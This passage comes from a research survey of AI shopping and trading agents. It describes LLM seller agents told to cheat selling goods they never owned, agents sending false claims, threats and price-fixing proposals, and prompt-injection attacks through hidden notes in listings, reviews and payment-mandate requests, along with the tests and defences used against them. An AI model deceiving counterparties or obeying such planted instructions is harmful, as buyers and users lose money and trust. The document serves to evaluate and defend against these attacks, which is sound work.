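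Buyers who inspected an item saw a quality score from 0 to 100 that the platform had stored with the listing. The scale has six bands, including "good" (60 to 81) and "like new" (82 to 94). When a seller creates a listing, the platform looks for a matching item in the seller's stock and copies its score. If it finds no match, it draws a score from the band the seller claimed. One GPT-OSS-120B seller advertised a like-new vacuum cleaner that it never owned, and a GPT-5.5 buyer agreed to pay $150 and inspected it. For such a listing, the platform draws a score from the "like new" band, so the inspection appears to confirm the seller's false claim.

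Across all runs, inspection returned a number 16,396 times, and 99.8% of these numbers matched the seller's claim. Buyers inspected before confirming 1,422 deals in which the item was missing or overstated, and the number matched the claim in 1,407 of them. Buyers had been told that inspection would show the condition recorded by the platform, so they had good reason to confirm.

The exceptions suggest that buyers would have acted on better information. In the runs with the order to cheat, inspection returned a number below the claimed band in 38 deals. Buyers cancelled 31 of these deals and completed six. The platform also logged 2,319 warnings that an inspected listing did not match the seller's stock, but did not show them to buyers.

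Roughly two-thirds of the 370 unsafe deals involved an item that the seller did not have at the time. A buyer who met the seller in person would notice, for example, that there was no vacuum cleaner, so this part of the result depends heavily on the simulation. An overstated condition is easier to miss in person, particularly for an agent that relies on a reading supplied by someone else.

Some buyer agents failed in a way that the tool cannot explain, by completing deals before the evidence was in, for instance before the delivery date. During the first 30 days, this happened in 321 of 1,047 committed deals in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's market, 88 of 1,342 in GPT-5.5's and 49 of 818 in GPT-5.4-mini's. The order to cheat also raised the share of unsafe deals most in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's market, by 24.5 percentage points, compared with 16.3 in GPT-5.5's and 5.2 in GPT-5.4-mini's. Completing deals early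 may have contributed, but the markets also differ in their stock and trading histories, so these figures cannot be used to rank the buyer models.

Lies about reputation were much less effective than lies about goods. In the first 30 days, agents sent or published 282 claims about reputation that the platform's records did not support. Wang and colleagues found no case in which another agent relied on one. This result is not certain, because another model, GPT-5, judged whether anyone had relied on a claim. When people rechecked 200 of its judgments of all kinds, they agreed with 94% but found four failures that had gone further than GPT-5 had recognised. False claims of popularity had worked well in several of the listing tests, but there the model could not look up the seller's record.

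### How much cheating would earn with a working inspection

Wang and colleagues then recalculated the results for an ideal inspection, assuming that a buyer that inspected a missing or overstated item would have discovered the problem and refused to buy. This cancels 356 of the 370 unsafe deals. The other 14 were all for items shipped to buyers in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's market, who had no chance to inspect them. Eleven involved an overstated condition, two an item the seller never had, and one an item it had already sold.

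The recalculation also removes the profit from cheating. These are the average simulated weekly earnings of the tested agents.

| | Ordinary instructions | Told to cheat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the market recorded them | $20.19 | $32.80 | $12.60 |
| With ideal inspection | $17.65 | $18.18 | $0.53 |

Most of the original $12.60 difference came from agents selling things they never had. With ideal inspection, the difference is too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-5.4, which cheated the most, would have fared worst from its dishonesty, earning $6.85 when ordered to cheat, compared with $21.95 under ordinary instructions.

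The fall from about $33 to $18.18 is how much less the cheats would have earned. It does not measure buyers' losses, which would require knowing what the goods were worth to them. The earnings also depend on an accounting rule that excludes any item whose recorded cost is more than ten times its sale price. Without the rule, the difference is not statistically clear even before the recalculation.

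The ideal inspection exists only in the scoring, so no buyer agent received the corrected information and no seller agent could respond to losing a sale. Sellers that kept failing inspections might give up cheating, or they might insist on shipping, where the platform offers no inspection. The recalculation does show that sellers' profits from cheating depended on buyers being unable to see the true condition of the goods.

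### False claims between rival businesses

BazaarBench's instruction to cheat is its least realistic part if most businesses simply tell their agents to make money. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents write to each other when they are instructed to run a business profitably. The study analysed 2,583 emails from 20 simulations, each lasting one simulated year, in which agents on 13 different models run competing vending-machine businesses. The agents start with $500, set their own prices, and can send each other money and products. Li and colleagues searched the instructions they could recover and found nothing that encouraged or discouraged deception.

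They classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, a category that covers false factual claims, manipulation, threats and proposals to fix prices. Two other models repeated the classification and got 11.5% and 10.4%. Misaligned emails appeared in all 20 simulations, and every model sent some.

About a fifth of these emails concerned price-fixing, which harms the vending machines' customers but does not deceive the agent that receives the email. Excluding price-fixing, roughly one email in ten contained a false claim, manipulation or a threat. Most of these were false claims, which appeared in about 8% of all emails. Including price-fixing, the rates for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, but one model sent only 21 emails, so the ranking is unreliable.

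It is unclear whether the false claims were lies. Li and colleagues compared each claim with the simulator's records, which can show that a claim was wrong but not that the sender knew. Most of the false claims were about past payments or deliveries. Senders could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their own bank records, and in 73% of cases they had read those records within the previous simulated day, which looks like carelessness at least as much as deceit. In the main analysis, recorded reasoning was available for 131 false claims and confirmed an intention to mislead in none of them. However, the researchers saw only summaries of the reasoning, and in 69 other emails that had seemed harmless, the summary showed that the sender was knowingly misrepresenting something.

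An agent was more likely to send a misaligned email when it was short of stock, although this link weakened when the other two models classified the emails. Falling revenue made no detectable difference. The odds of a misaligned email fell by about 10% every 30 days as the end of the year approached, a drop of nearly three-quarters over the year. In the interviews, by contrast, all the GPT-4o sellers had predicted that they would sell low quality in the last round. Li and colleagues cannot say whether the decline happened because agents settled into routine dealings or for some other reason.

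There is less evidence about the agents that received misaligned emails, but they were more likely to send them back. If any of a trading partner's last five emails to an agent was misaligned, the odds that the agent's next email to that partner would be misaligned were 1.65 times as high. For an agent that would otherwise send a misaligned email 12.6% of the time, that means about 19%.

Agents carried out 56.9% of the money or product transfers they had promised in misaligned emails, compared with 31.5% of those promised in neutral ones. These figures measure whether senders kept their word, not whether recipients acted on what they read. An agent that proposes fixing prices and promises a delivery to seal the arrangement counts as following through when it makes the delivery, even though it has deceived nobody. The classification depends only on an email's content, so the 12.6% measures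 misconduct in writing, not harm. To find out how often a false claim cost the recipient money, researchers would have to match each claim with what the recipient paid or shipped next, and compare that with what the same recipient did after an honest email.

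## How the models of late 2026 respond to fake deals and hidden instructions

The newest evidence on current models comes from simpler tests than the simulated markets. The buyer agent reads fixed listings and chooses among them, and no seller agent answers questions or changes its story, so the tests do not measure how the buyer would handle a dishonest seller that responds to it. In these tests, the best models now ignore nearly all planted commands, but most models still often buy an offer that is too good to be true.

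### A $6 candle with 39,000 reviews

Slobodan Manic, a columnist for Search Engine Journal, ran the Christmas-shopping test on 14 and 15 November 2026. He sent nine models to buy six presents: a scented candle, slippers, a blanket, a skincare set, a Bluetooth speaker and an air fryer. For each present he wrote ten listings in the format Shopify uses to send product data to shopping agents. Eight were ordinary offers that each stood out in one way, such as a higher rating, an award or a lower price. The ninth contained a note, hidden from people, telling agents to choose it.

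The tenth was the fake deal, which had a perfect 5.0 rating from tens of thousands of reviews and cost a fifth to a quarter as much as the others. The fake candle, for example, cost $6 and had 39,000 reviews, while the real candles cost $24 to $40. An agent could have noticed the problem from the listing alone. If the shop rounds ratings to one decimal place, a 5.0 means that at most about one reviewer in 20 gave fewer than five stars, which is hard to believe of 39,000 people.

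Each model made 360 trips with the fake on the shelf. Overall, the models bought it on 37% of those trips, but the rates for individual models ranged from zero to 60%.

| Developer | Top model | Middle model | Fast, cheap model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5: 0% | Claude Sonnet: 57% | Claude Haiku 5.5: 60% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon: 16% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 50% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite: 42% |
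| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol: 22% | GPT-6.1 Terra: 48% | GPT-6 Luna: 39% |

Manic's article does not give version numbers for the Claude models. Those for Opus and Haiku come from a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев*.

Opus's result of zero in 360 trips is strong evidence that it avoids this kind of fake deal, but much weaker evidence that it would avoid a different kind, such as a fake with a 4.8 rating and 30% off. Every fake followed the same pattern, and the trips were variations on six shelves, so they weren't independent. If they had been, the result would rule out a true rate above about 0.8% at the 95% confidence level.

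### Doubts that did not stop the purchase

In 315 cases, models wrote that a deal looked suspicious, and in 137 of those they bought the fake anyway. Claude Sonnet, about to buy an air fryer from an invented shop, wrote that the low price could be a trap but that "nothing in the data points to that". The low price was part of that data, but Sonnet apparently needed further evidence of fraud to turn the deal down.

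The models wrote down a doubt in only 137 of their purchases of the fake, or 11%. Some models don't show their reasoning, so there may have been more doubts than Manic could count.

Buying a suspicious bargain isn't always irrational. Suppose that a candle is worth $40 to the user and a real one costs $30, for a gain of $10. The fake costs $6, so the user gains $34 if a candle arrives and loses $6 if nothing does. If q is the chance that the offer is genuine, the expected gain is

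34q − 6(1 − q) = 40q − 6,

which is more than $10 whenever q is above 40%. An agent that thought the offer had an even chance of being real would be right to buy it by this arithmetic. The calculation leaves out stolen card details and a missing present on Christmas morning, either of which could easily reverse the answer.

The agents' failure to ask is harder to excuse. They had a tool for asking the user questions, and in the 315 trips where they stated a doubt, they used it ten times, always to ask about slipper size. None asked whether the user wanted to risk the deal.

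Manic compares this with a Stanford test of six chatbots on same-day news, in which researchers added a false detail to some questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged the false detail 78% of the time but answered correctly only 46% of the time. In both tests, a model could notice a problem and still fail to act on it.

### The effect of the request and the order

Manic worded his requests in three ways, each used in a third of the trips, and the wording made a large difference.

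| What the user asked for | Share of trips in which the models bought the fake |
|---|---|
| The best value | 53% |
| The very best | 40% |
| No preference | 19% |

The fake deal had the highest rating and the lowest price, so it looked like the best choice to an agent told to look for quality or value. Even without such a goal, the models bought it on about one trip in five.

A clearer goal can help when the listings are honest. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight models in a simulated shop where the agent had to request each piece of information separately, according to Market Business News' *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (2026). When each request carried a simulated cost of $10, models with a vague goal chose the coffee with the lowest price per weight in 29% of sessions, compared with 83% for models told to find the lowest price per weight. Their paper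 has not been peer-reviewed. Naming a criterion seems to make an agent pay more attention to it, which helps the user unless a dishonest seller has given false information about that criterion, in which case it helps the seller.

The models also bought the fake almost twice as often when it was listed first. In a real marketplace, a fake might come first more often than one time in ten. Manic found in October that Shopify's catalogue ranks products with more reviews higher, as he reported in an earlier article for Search Engine Journal. If invented reviews count towards that ranking, they would both move a fake up the list and make it look popular.

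The experiment cannot show which part of the fake persuaded the models, because its rating, review count and price all differed from those of the other listings. Manic concludes that the rating decides which listing the models buy, based on the 2,916 trips without the fake. In those trips, the models usually bought the best-rated listing, and listings with a real lower price made up only 16% of purchases. The models bought a listing with an award only 25 times and one with a crossed-out "was" price once. MIT Media Lab researchers similarly concluded from their web-shop experiments that shopping agents follow simple, brittle rules.

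Price must have played some part as well as rating, because the buyer agents chose the fake more often when asked for the best value than when asked for the very best. To separate the two influences, an experiment could offer one fake with a perfect rating at an ordinary price and another with an ordinary rating at $6.

The award's poor results also qualify the finding from earlier listing tests that claims of authority work well. Buecheler and colleagues, for example, used two otherwise equivalent products, while on Manic's shelves the product with the award competed against one with a better rating and nearly always lost.

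### The hidden note

Across 6,156 trips by nine models, only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose the listing with the hidden note. It did so 14 times in about 684 trips, or roughly 2% of the time.

Even those 14 sales may not be due to the note. The experiment didn't include the same listing without the note, which would probably have won a few sales too. The note might also have made some models less likely to buy, but the experiment couldn't detect this either, because a plain listing would have had so few sales to lose.

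Still, an embedded instruction that worked even moderately well would have won far more than 14 sales. Such instructions had worked more often on Bing in 2024, on GPT-4o in the Magentic Marketplace and on the open-weight models in Liu's negotiations. But Manic tried only one note per shelf, and a seller whose note failed would try another.

### Prompt injection in system cards

Developers report the results of repeated attacks in the *system card*, the document they publish about a new model's tests and risks. The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, in which the command arrives in material the agent reads while working. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

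| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. The number of attempts therefore has to accompany any such figure. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

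1 − (1 − p)^k.

For Opus 5, this formula gives about 3% after 15 attempts, close to the reported 2%. It fits worse over longer attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that 4.7% of single attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in an earlier Gray Swan test. At that rate, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed 99% of the time, but the reported figure was 63%. Apparently some targets resisted every attempt, while others failed quickly.

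A dishonest seller can exploit this unevenness by changing its listing from week to week, keeping the version that sells, and showing that version to every agent running on the same model. Customers' agents would then meet the most effective attack, and a 0.2% average over many different attacks is a poor guide to how well that one works.

An agent's vulnerability also depends on how it reads a shop. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, with extended thinking and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one attack had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. Manic's models received product data in a fixed format, whereas an agent that clicks through ordinary web pages sees much more text and many more images that a seller controls.

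Browser agents have become better at resisting prompt injection since then. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic had professional attackers test Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments that it had kept out of the model's training. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes Anthropic's report of no successful attacks on Opus 5 browser agents in 129 scenarios, apparently the same set. Even with no successes in 129 scenarios, the true attack success rate could be as high as about 2%. The article also mentions that OpenAI admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

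OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) later reported a large improvement too. The share of indirect injections that the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. OpenAI attributes this to *adversarial training*, in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red keeps producing malicious instructions and the model learns to resist them while still doing its legitimate task.

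The test attacks also came from GPT-Red, so Astra may have been better prepared for them than for attacks from another source. In its tests of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's refusals), OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. OpenAI does not mention a similar precaution in its description of the injection test.

Astra's failure rate of 0.21% and Opus 5's rate of 0.2% on one attempt come from different attacks, so they cannot be used to rank the models. Both tests also cover prompt injection in general, where a successful attack may make the agent leak a file or run a command. A seller's note may be harder to recognise because it asks the agent to choose a product, which the user also wants it to do.

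### Fake shops in ordinary chatbots

Manic called the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, rather than through the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude applications, which may add their own checks. All his shops were invented. But he published every request and answer, and the whole test cost $69.97, so other researchers can easily check or repeat it.

A test of the applications themselves suggests they don't reliably screen out risky shops. In September 2026 the brand-protection company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands. Origo's *Veszélyes webáruházakat ajánlhat a ChatGPT, a Gemini és a Perplexity* (2026) reports that at least one risky website appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. The rate was about twice as high for small brands as for large ones. Questions about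 a brand's shops in particular countries produced a risky address in 16% of answers, and sometimes the regional shop did not exist.

Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended buying from it, 34% mentioned it without a warning and 9% warned the user. ChatGPT warned the user in 24% of its risky answers. If Podqi asked each service the same number of questions, ChatGPT gave roughly four-fifths of all the warnings, and the other two services together warned in only about 3% of their risky answers. Gemini showed the fewest risky sites, but on that assumption it hardly ever warned about them.

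These rates are not comparable with Manic's, because the chatbots recommended shops but bought nothing. Podqi also sells protection against the kind of fraud it was counting. Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns* (2026) reports that just over half of the 718 websites Podqi flagged were inactive. The other 351 were fraudulent. An inactive site can't take a payment unless someone revives the address. The test still shows that fake shops reach users through the finished products, whatever checks those products contain.

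### Capability, family or training

Regrouping Manic's results by developer and by tier gives a first answer to what makes a model resistant to fake deals.

| Group of three models | Bought the fake |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 39% |
| Google | 36% |
| OpenAI | 36% |
| Top models | 13% |
| Middle models | 52% |
| Fast models | 47% |

Knowing who made a model barely helps predict whether it will buy the fake. Anthropic's average includes the best result in the test and the two worst, and Opus and Sonnet differ by 57 percentage points.

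Capability explains the results better, since each developer's top model bought the fake least often. But resistance did not increase steadily with capability. At Google and OpenAI, the fast, cheap model bought the fake less often than the middle one, by 7 and 9 points. Differences of that size might not recur with other products, but they don't suggest that a moderate increase in capability helps. Manic's "top" tier also isn't always a developer's strongest model, as he did not test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI described in September as its most capable broadly deployed model.

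Model family predicts resistance to planted commands but not to fake deals. All four Claude models in the Gray Swan comparison did better than every model from another developer, and Sonnet 5 was within 4 points of Opus 5. A developer that trains against planted commands can apply the same methods to all its models, which would explain this difference. OpenAI's account of Astra supports this explanation, although other changes to the model may have contributed.

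Training a model to distrust commands does not necessarily teach it to distrust numbers, because a shopping agent is supposed to use ratings. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, resisted 15 injection attempts about 94% of the time, while the Sonnet in Manic's test bought the fake on more than half of its trips. Resistance to one form of false claim also may not carry over to another. In 2025, invented awards in the Magentic Marketplace had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5, but those were boasts in a restaurant's own description, which are easier to discount than a rating in a data field.

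It is not known why Opus never bought the fake. Manic guesses that Anthropic trained it to look for this kind of deal. Opus may also tend to make unremarkable choices. In Manic's earlier coffee test, Opus 5 called a medium roast "the safest crowd-pleaser", and an agent that prefers the safe option would avoid a $6 candle without suspecting fraud. Manic has published the reasons Opus gave for its purchases, and they might distinguish between these explanations. A series of less and less obvious fakes would be a better test. A model that recognises fraud should keep rejecting them even when the price and rating look normal, as long as some other clue remains.

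## Which buyer-side safeguards have been shown to work

A model that has resisted every known trick may still fall for a new one, so developers also put safeguards around the model at four stages of a purchase. Experiments have tested few of these safeguards against dishonest sellers, and even fewer against sellers who could then change tactics.

| Stage | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Rules drawn from past attacks | Measured against dishonest opponents |
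| Instructions | General advice to bargain harder | Measured against ordinary sellers |
| Reading | Keeping seller text apart from instructions | Prototypes that block commands by design |
| Verification | Ratings and records of past trades | Measured against dishonest traders |
| Payment | Spending caps and user confirmation | Proposed in payment standards |
| Payment | Signed payment mandates | Attacked in test systems |

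### Rules drawn from past attacks

The cheapest safeguard is a better prompt. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang and colleagues used the records of their own successful attacks to write one:

1. They picked out the games that had gone worst for the target. In the auction, these were games in which the attacker won an item worth 30 for 5 or less. In the other three, they were games that the target finished with a loss, although it could have walked away with zero.
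2. They gave these records to the target model and had it write a short list of notes on its recurring mistakes.
3. They put the notes in front of the target's original prompt and changed nothing else.

The targets then played the same attacker again. These are their average surpluses in the game of dividing 100, in which a deal creates a total surplus of 40.

| Target model | Without the rules | With the rules |
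|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.10 | 9.30 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.40 | 5.70 |

All six models went from an average loss to an average gain. In the chip rental and the jointly funded project, the targets' average surplus also rose sharply and became positive. In the auction, the attacker no longer won for 5 or less.

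The rules did not restore the targets' earnings to their level before the attacker was optimised, which was about 18 to 20 each if every game ended in a deal. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, seems to have learned to turn down losses but not to bargain for more. It probably accepted 31 or 32 out of 100 in nearly every game, just above its cost of 30. The confidence interval for its improvement is only 0.6 wide, which is too narrow for a mixture of fair deals and refusals.

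Wang and colleagues did not rerun the search that had produced the attacker's instructions before this test, so the attacker could adapt only by responding to the target within a game. They mention preliminary tests against newly optimised attackers, in which the rules still worked in most settings but a minority of cases needed more rounds of attack and defense. They give no figures for these tests, so the improvements in the table apply only to attacks that the rules were written to stop.

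In the chip rental, the attacker was the buyer, so the rules protected a seller agent rather than a buyer agent. The hardened agents also faced only attackers, so the results do not show whether the rules would make an agent refuse good offers from honest sellers.

### Advice to bargain harder

In *SocialReasoning-Bench*, Microsoft Research tested more general advice, called *defensive prompting*, which told the agent to consult every available source and push for the best possible outcome for its user. In the marketplace, this raised GPT-5.4's share of the available surplus by 0.12. If the buyer would pay at most $80 and the seller would accept no less than $40, that would lower the price by $4.80. The advice barely changed GPT-4.1's results, and its effect on the other two models fell in between.

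Microsoft Research reports these gains separately from its stress test with adversarial sellers. The gains are evidence that a prompt can improve an agent's bargaining, but not that it helps the agent resist manipulation.

The distilled rules brought improvements of up to 32 out of an available 40, but most of their apparent advantage comes from how each study counts losses. SocialReasoning-Bench never scores a purchase below zero. On that scale, the targets in the table would have started at about zero and ended between 0.04 and 0.23, so GPT-5.4's gain of 0.12 is in the same range. Both kinds of prompt left most of the surplus with the other side.

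### Tricks that the rule writer did not imagine

Huang and colleagues, who generated bargaining tactics from Wikipedia articles, argue that rules such as "reject suspicious requests" stop only the attacks that the person writing them can imagine. For example, few people would think to write a rule against payment software with a mathematical price limit. They did not test this by giving their seller agents rules, but Wang and colleagues' preliminary results are consistent with it, since some newly optimised attackers got past the old rules.

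Drawing rules from an automated search replaces the dependence on human imagination with a dependence on what the search happened to find.

Some rules work even if nobody anticipated the tactic. A seller in the coffee market who never accepts less than $4 per bean cannot suffer the losses that Huang and colleagues counted, however odd the story it is told. The equivalent for a buyer is a maximum price, which protects against any trick that raises the price but not against bad goods sold at a low price.

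Training can change an agent's behaviour more than a prompt does. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, training lowered a small model's average opening offer from 96% to 36% of its reservation price, and the model stopped giving away private information. But the skill carried over poorly to scheduling meetings. The marketplace-trained model arranged a meeting in 92% of cases, yet in 63% its user gained nothing. A buyer agent trained to haggle might be just as unprepared for a seller that lies about the goods.

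### Keeping seller text away from the agent

To stop prompt injection, a developer can split the buyer agent into two models. The first reads the untrusted text but cannot buy anything. The second makes the purchases and receives only the first model's answers, in a restricted format.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) applies this design to a shopping agent that searches a website, opens product pages and clicks to buy. Anyone can post a review on those pages, so an attacker could plant commands in one. In the defended version, the reading model turns each review into two whole numbers, and the buying agent sees only those numbers. They measure how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant the review is.

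The effect depends on what the review contains.

| Review | What reaches the agent that buys |
|---|---|
| Genuine praise | High support |
| A command to buy another product | Two numbers, without the command |
| Invented praise | High support |

The buying agent receives only a numerical score from the reading model, so a seller's command does not reach it, even if the command's wording is new. This is an advantage over a filter, which has to recognise an attack to remove it. A command might still cause the reading model to report a higher score, but this would not give the seller control of the agent.

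Separation keeps the seller from giving the buyer agent orders, but the agent still has to decide which claims to believe. When a review is fake, the reading model accurately reports that it supports the product but cannot detect that the reviewer never bought it. An invented award would also get through if the format had a field for awards.

Another approach hides the untrusted parts of a web page before the agent sees them. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), a language model receives the structure of a page with all the text removed. It marks where outsiders can put content, such as descriptions, photographs and reviews, and then checks for places it missed. Because this model never reads the outsiders' text, instructions in that text cannot influence what it hides.

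Masking hinders a shopping agent more than it would hinder an agent that only needs to press the right buttons. If a restaurant mentions outdoor seating only in its description, an agent that cannot see the description cannot tell whether the restaurant suits a user who wants to sit outside. A developer could instead give the agent a yes-or-no answer about the seating, but the restaurant could lie about that too.

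Separating text from instructions would help some models more than others. For the open-weight models in Liu's negotiations, it would address the only tactic that had a measurable effect. The models in the Christmas-shopping test almost never chose the listing with the hidden note. Separation would not have stopped them from buying the fake deals, because they were acting on a price, a rating and a review count.

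### Checking a purchase against the request

A developer can also let the agent read everything but check its actions before they take effect. In one case from *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a user asked for a specific smart watch by product number. A review of the watch contained a message, written as if it came from the user, telling the agent to buy a different product first. The agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, identified the other product as a pair of running shoes but still put them in the cart.

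The proposed defense for such cases is a *tool guard*, which applies a policy to each action the agent tries to take. A simple policy could refuse any product number the user had not given, so it would reject the running shoes without analyzing the message that led the agent to them.

Most shopping requests are less exact. If the user asks for a smart watch under $200, many products satisfy the request. The guard could still reject running shoes, but it could not reject a poor watch that the agent chose because of an instruction in a review.

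### Records that a seller cannot rewrite

Buyers need evidence from someone other than the seller to guard against false claims. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) comes closest to directly testing a buyer-side safeguard against lying sellers. In its experiment, twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest operator controlled some of the sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones. Buyers saw a few listings at a time, decided whether to bid, and rated the seller after each purchase.

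Without any added safeguard, the buyers avoided much of the fraud. When the operator controlled nine of the twelve sellers, it took 10% to 17% of the revenue, depending on the buyer model. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while dishonest sellers' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. But the buyers did not use this difference systematically.

The researchers then put the buyer in a *harness*, software that structures how the model decides. In tests with six dishonest sellers and with Gemini 3 Flash as the buyer model, the harness cut the dishonest sellers' share of revenue by about 30% in relative terms, so a share of 8% would fall to 5.6%. Trading volume stayed about the same, so the drop was not explained by buyers buying less. The result covers only one model and one proportion of dishonest sellers, with three runs for each setting.

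*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested what happens when attackers learn to work around a shared record. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents bartered three goods for 200 rounds. Each could produce one good and needed the other two, so all had to trade. An agent could cheat by taking a partner's goods and delivering nothing. The simulation kept a public ledger of trades, and agents could send each other private messages.

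From round 51, Ng and Shen added attackers until 16 of the 34 agents were attackers. They rewrote the attackers' instructions five times, based on what had failed in earlier versions. The table compares the honest agents' total gain under each version with their gain when the attackers were simple programs that always cheated.

| Attackers' approach | Change in honest agents' total gain |
|---|---|
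| Naive sabotage | +14.0% |
| General false claims | −4.3% |
| False claims tied to real trades | −6.7% |
| Concentrating on well-connected traders | −2.4% |
| Lying to both partners in a trade | −2.4% |
| Unverifiable accusations and bait offers | −13.3% |

General lies did little damage, which Ng and Shen attribute to honest agents trusting the ledger over claims they could not verify. In the final version, the attackers stopped contradicting the ledger and instead cited a real trade, adding an accusation about the trader's motives, for example that it was saving its best offers for someone else. Honest agents could confirm the trade but could not check the accusation against any record. In the 50 rounds after the first attackers arrived, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367.

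A dishonest shop could cite a rival's genuine sales record and claim that the rival sends its worst stock to customers who use agents. A buyer agent that checks the sales record and finds it accurate may then be more likely to believe the claim about the stock.

The experiment is weaker evidence than the sequence of attacks suggests. Ng and Shen ran each version once, and the first set of attackers appeared to help the honest agents by 14%. They suggest that these attackers made trading easier, but if chance can produce a change of that size, it could also explain the 13.3% loss. The final version combined accusations with 766 bait offers, so either could have caused the damage. Every version included *mediation*, which lets a neutral party carry out a trade so that neither side can cheat. Ng and Shen never compared results with and without the ledger, so its contribution is their interpretation.

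Records and tests of the goods are harder for a seller to overcome by persuasion. According to Wang and colleagues' recalculation, an ideal inspection in BazaarBench would have removed nearly all the profit from cheating. In Lei and colleagues' market, sellers used warrants to stake their own money on their claims. Both safeguards depend on someone other than the seller to establish what was delivered.

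### Spending caps and signed mandates

Payment is the last chance to stop a bad purchase. A *spending cap* is a maximum price that the payment system enforces, whatever the model decides. Zhu and colleagues' buyer agents were given budgets in their instructions, but some exceeded them. A spending cap would have blocked those purchases.

A spending cap would not have blocked the fakes in the Christmas-shopping test. They were much cheaper than the other products, so any cap that allowed an ordinary purchase would also have allowed them. A cap limits how much the user can lose in one purchase, but the user still loses money when a cheap product never arrives.

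The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, adds proof of what the user approved. That proof is a *mandate*, a digitally signed authorisation that nobody can alter without breaking the signature. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe how version 0.2 works when the user is not there to approve the final purchase:

1. The user approves a set of limits, such as a maximum amount, on a screen that no language model controls.
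2. The agent chooses the goods, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout.
3. The agent signs one mandate for the purchase and another for the payment. Both contain a digital fingerprint of that checkout.
4. The merchant and the company that supplies the payment credential check the signatures, the fingerprint and the user's limits before any money moves.

If the user is present, they approve the final checkout themselves. Whether or not the user is present, a merchant cannot use a mandate signed for a $30 lamp to charge for a $300 one, because the fingerprint would not match.

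The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that Google released this version when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards. Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop the protocol further, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026).

### Attacks before the signature

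The published attacks on AP2 mostly influence what the agent asks the user to sign, rather than tampering with the signatures. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping agent on an earlier version of the protocol with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked it for basketball shoes and hid an instruction in one product's description. The agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, compared with none of the ten trials without the attack. Every mandate was still valid, even though the choice clearly contradicted something the user had asked for, such as a brand, in six of the ten attacked trials.

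The experiment covered one request and measured rankings, not completed purchases. In this version, the user had to approve the cart and might have noticed the wrong brand. Gemini 2.5 Flash had mostly withstood a basic injection in the Magentic Marketplace, so the result depends on the attack and on how the agent handles listings. Debi and colleagues recommend filters for incoming text and checks outside the model, but tested neither.

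Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight as high risk in at least one type of system. No complete public deployment was available, so they built their own test system and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight.

In one demonstration, a user wants a camera for no more than $50. The merchant claims in its terms that the agent may need permission to spend up to $80 to allow for changes at checkout. The agent writes the higher limit into the request and leaves out any restriction on who may receive the money. The user sees the merchant's explanation but no warning, and approves the request. The merchant then charges $80 for the camera, and the payment passes every check.

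This attack works only if someone has already made the mistake of weakening the part of the agent that compares the request with the user's wishes. Aviv and colleagues propose using fixed software instead of a language model to make this comparison. A merchant could then report a price or a fee, but nothing it wrote could raise the user's limit. The approval screen would also show the exact maximum and reject any maximum above that limit. These changes would restore the spending cap but would not improve the quality of the camera the user receives.

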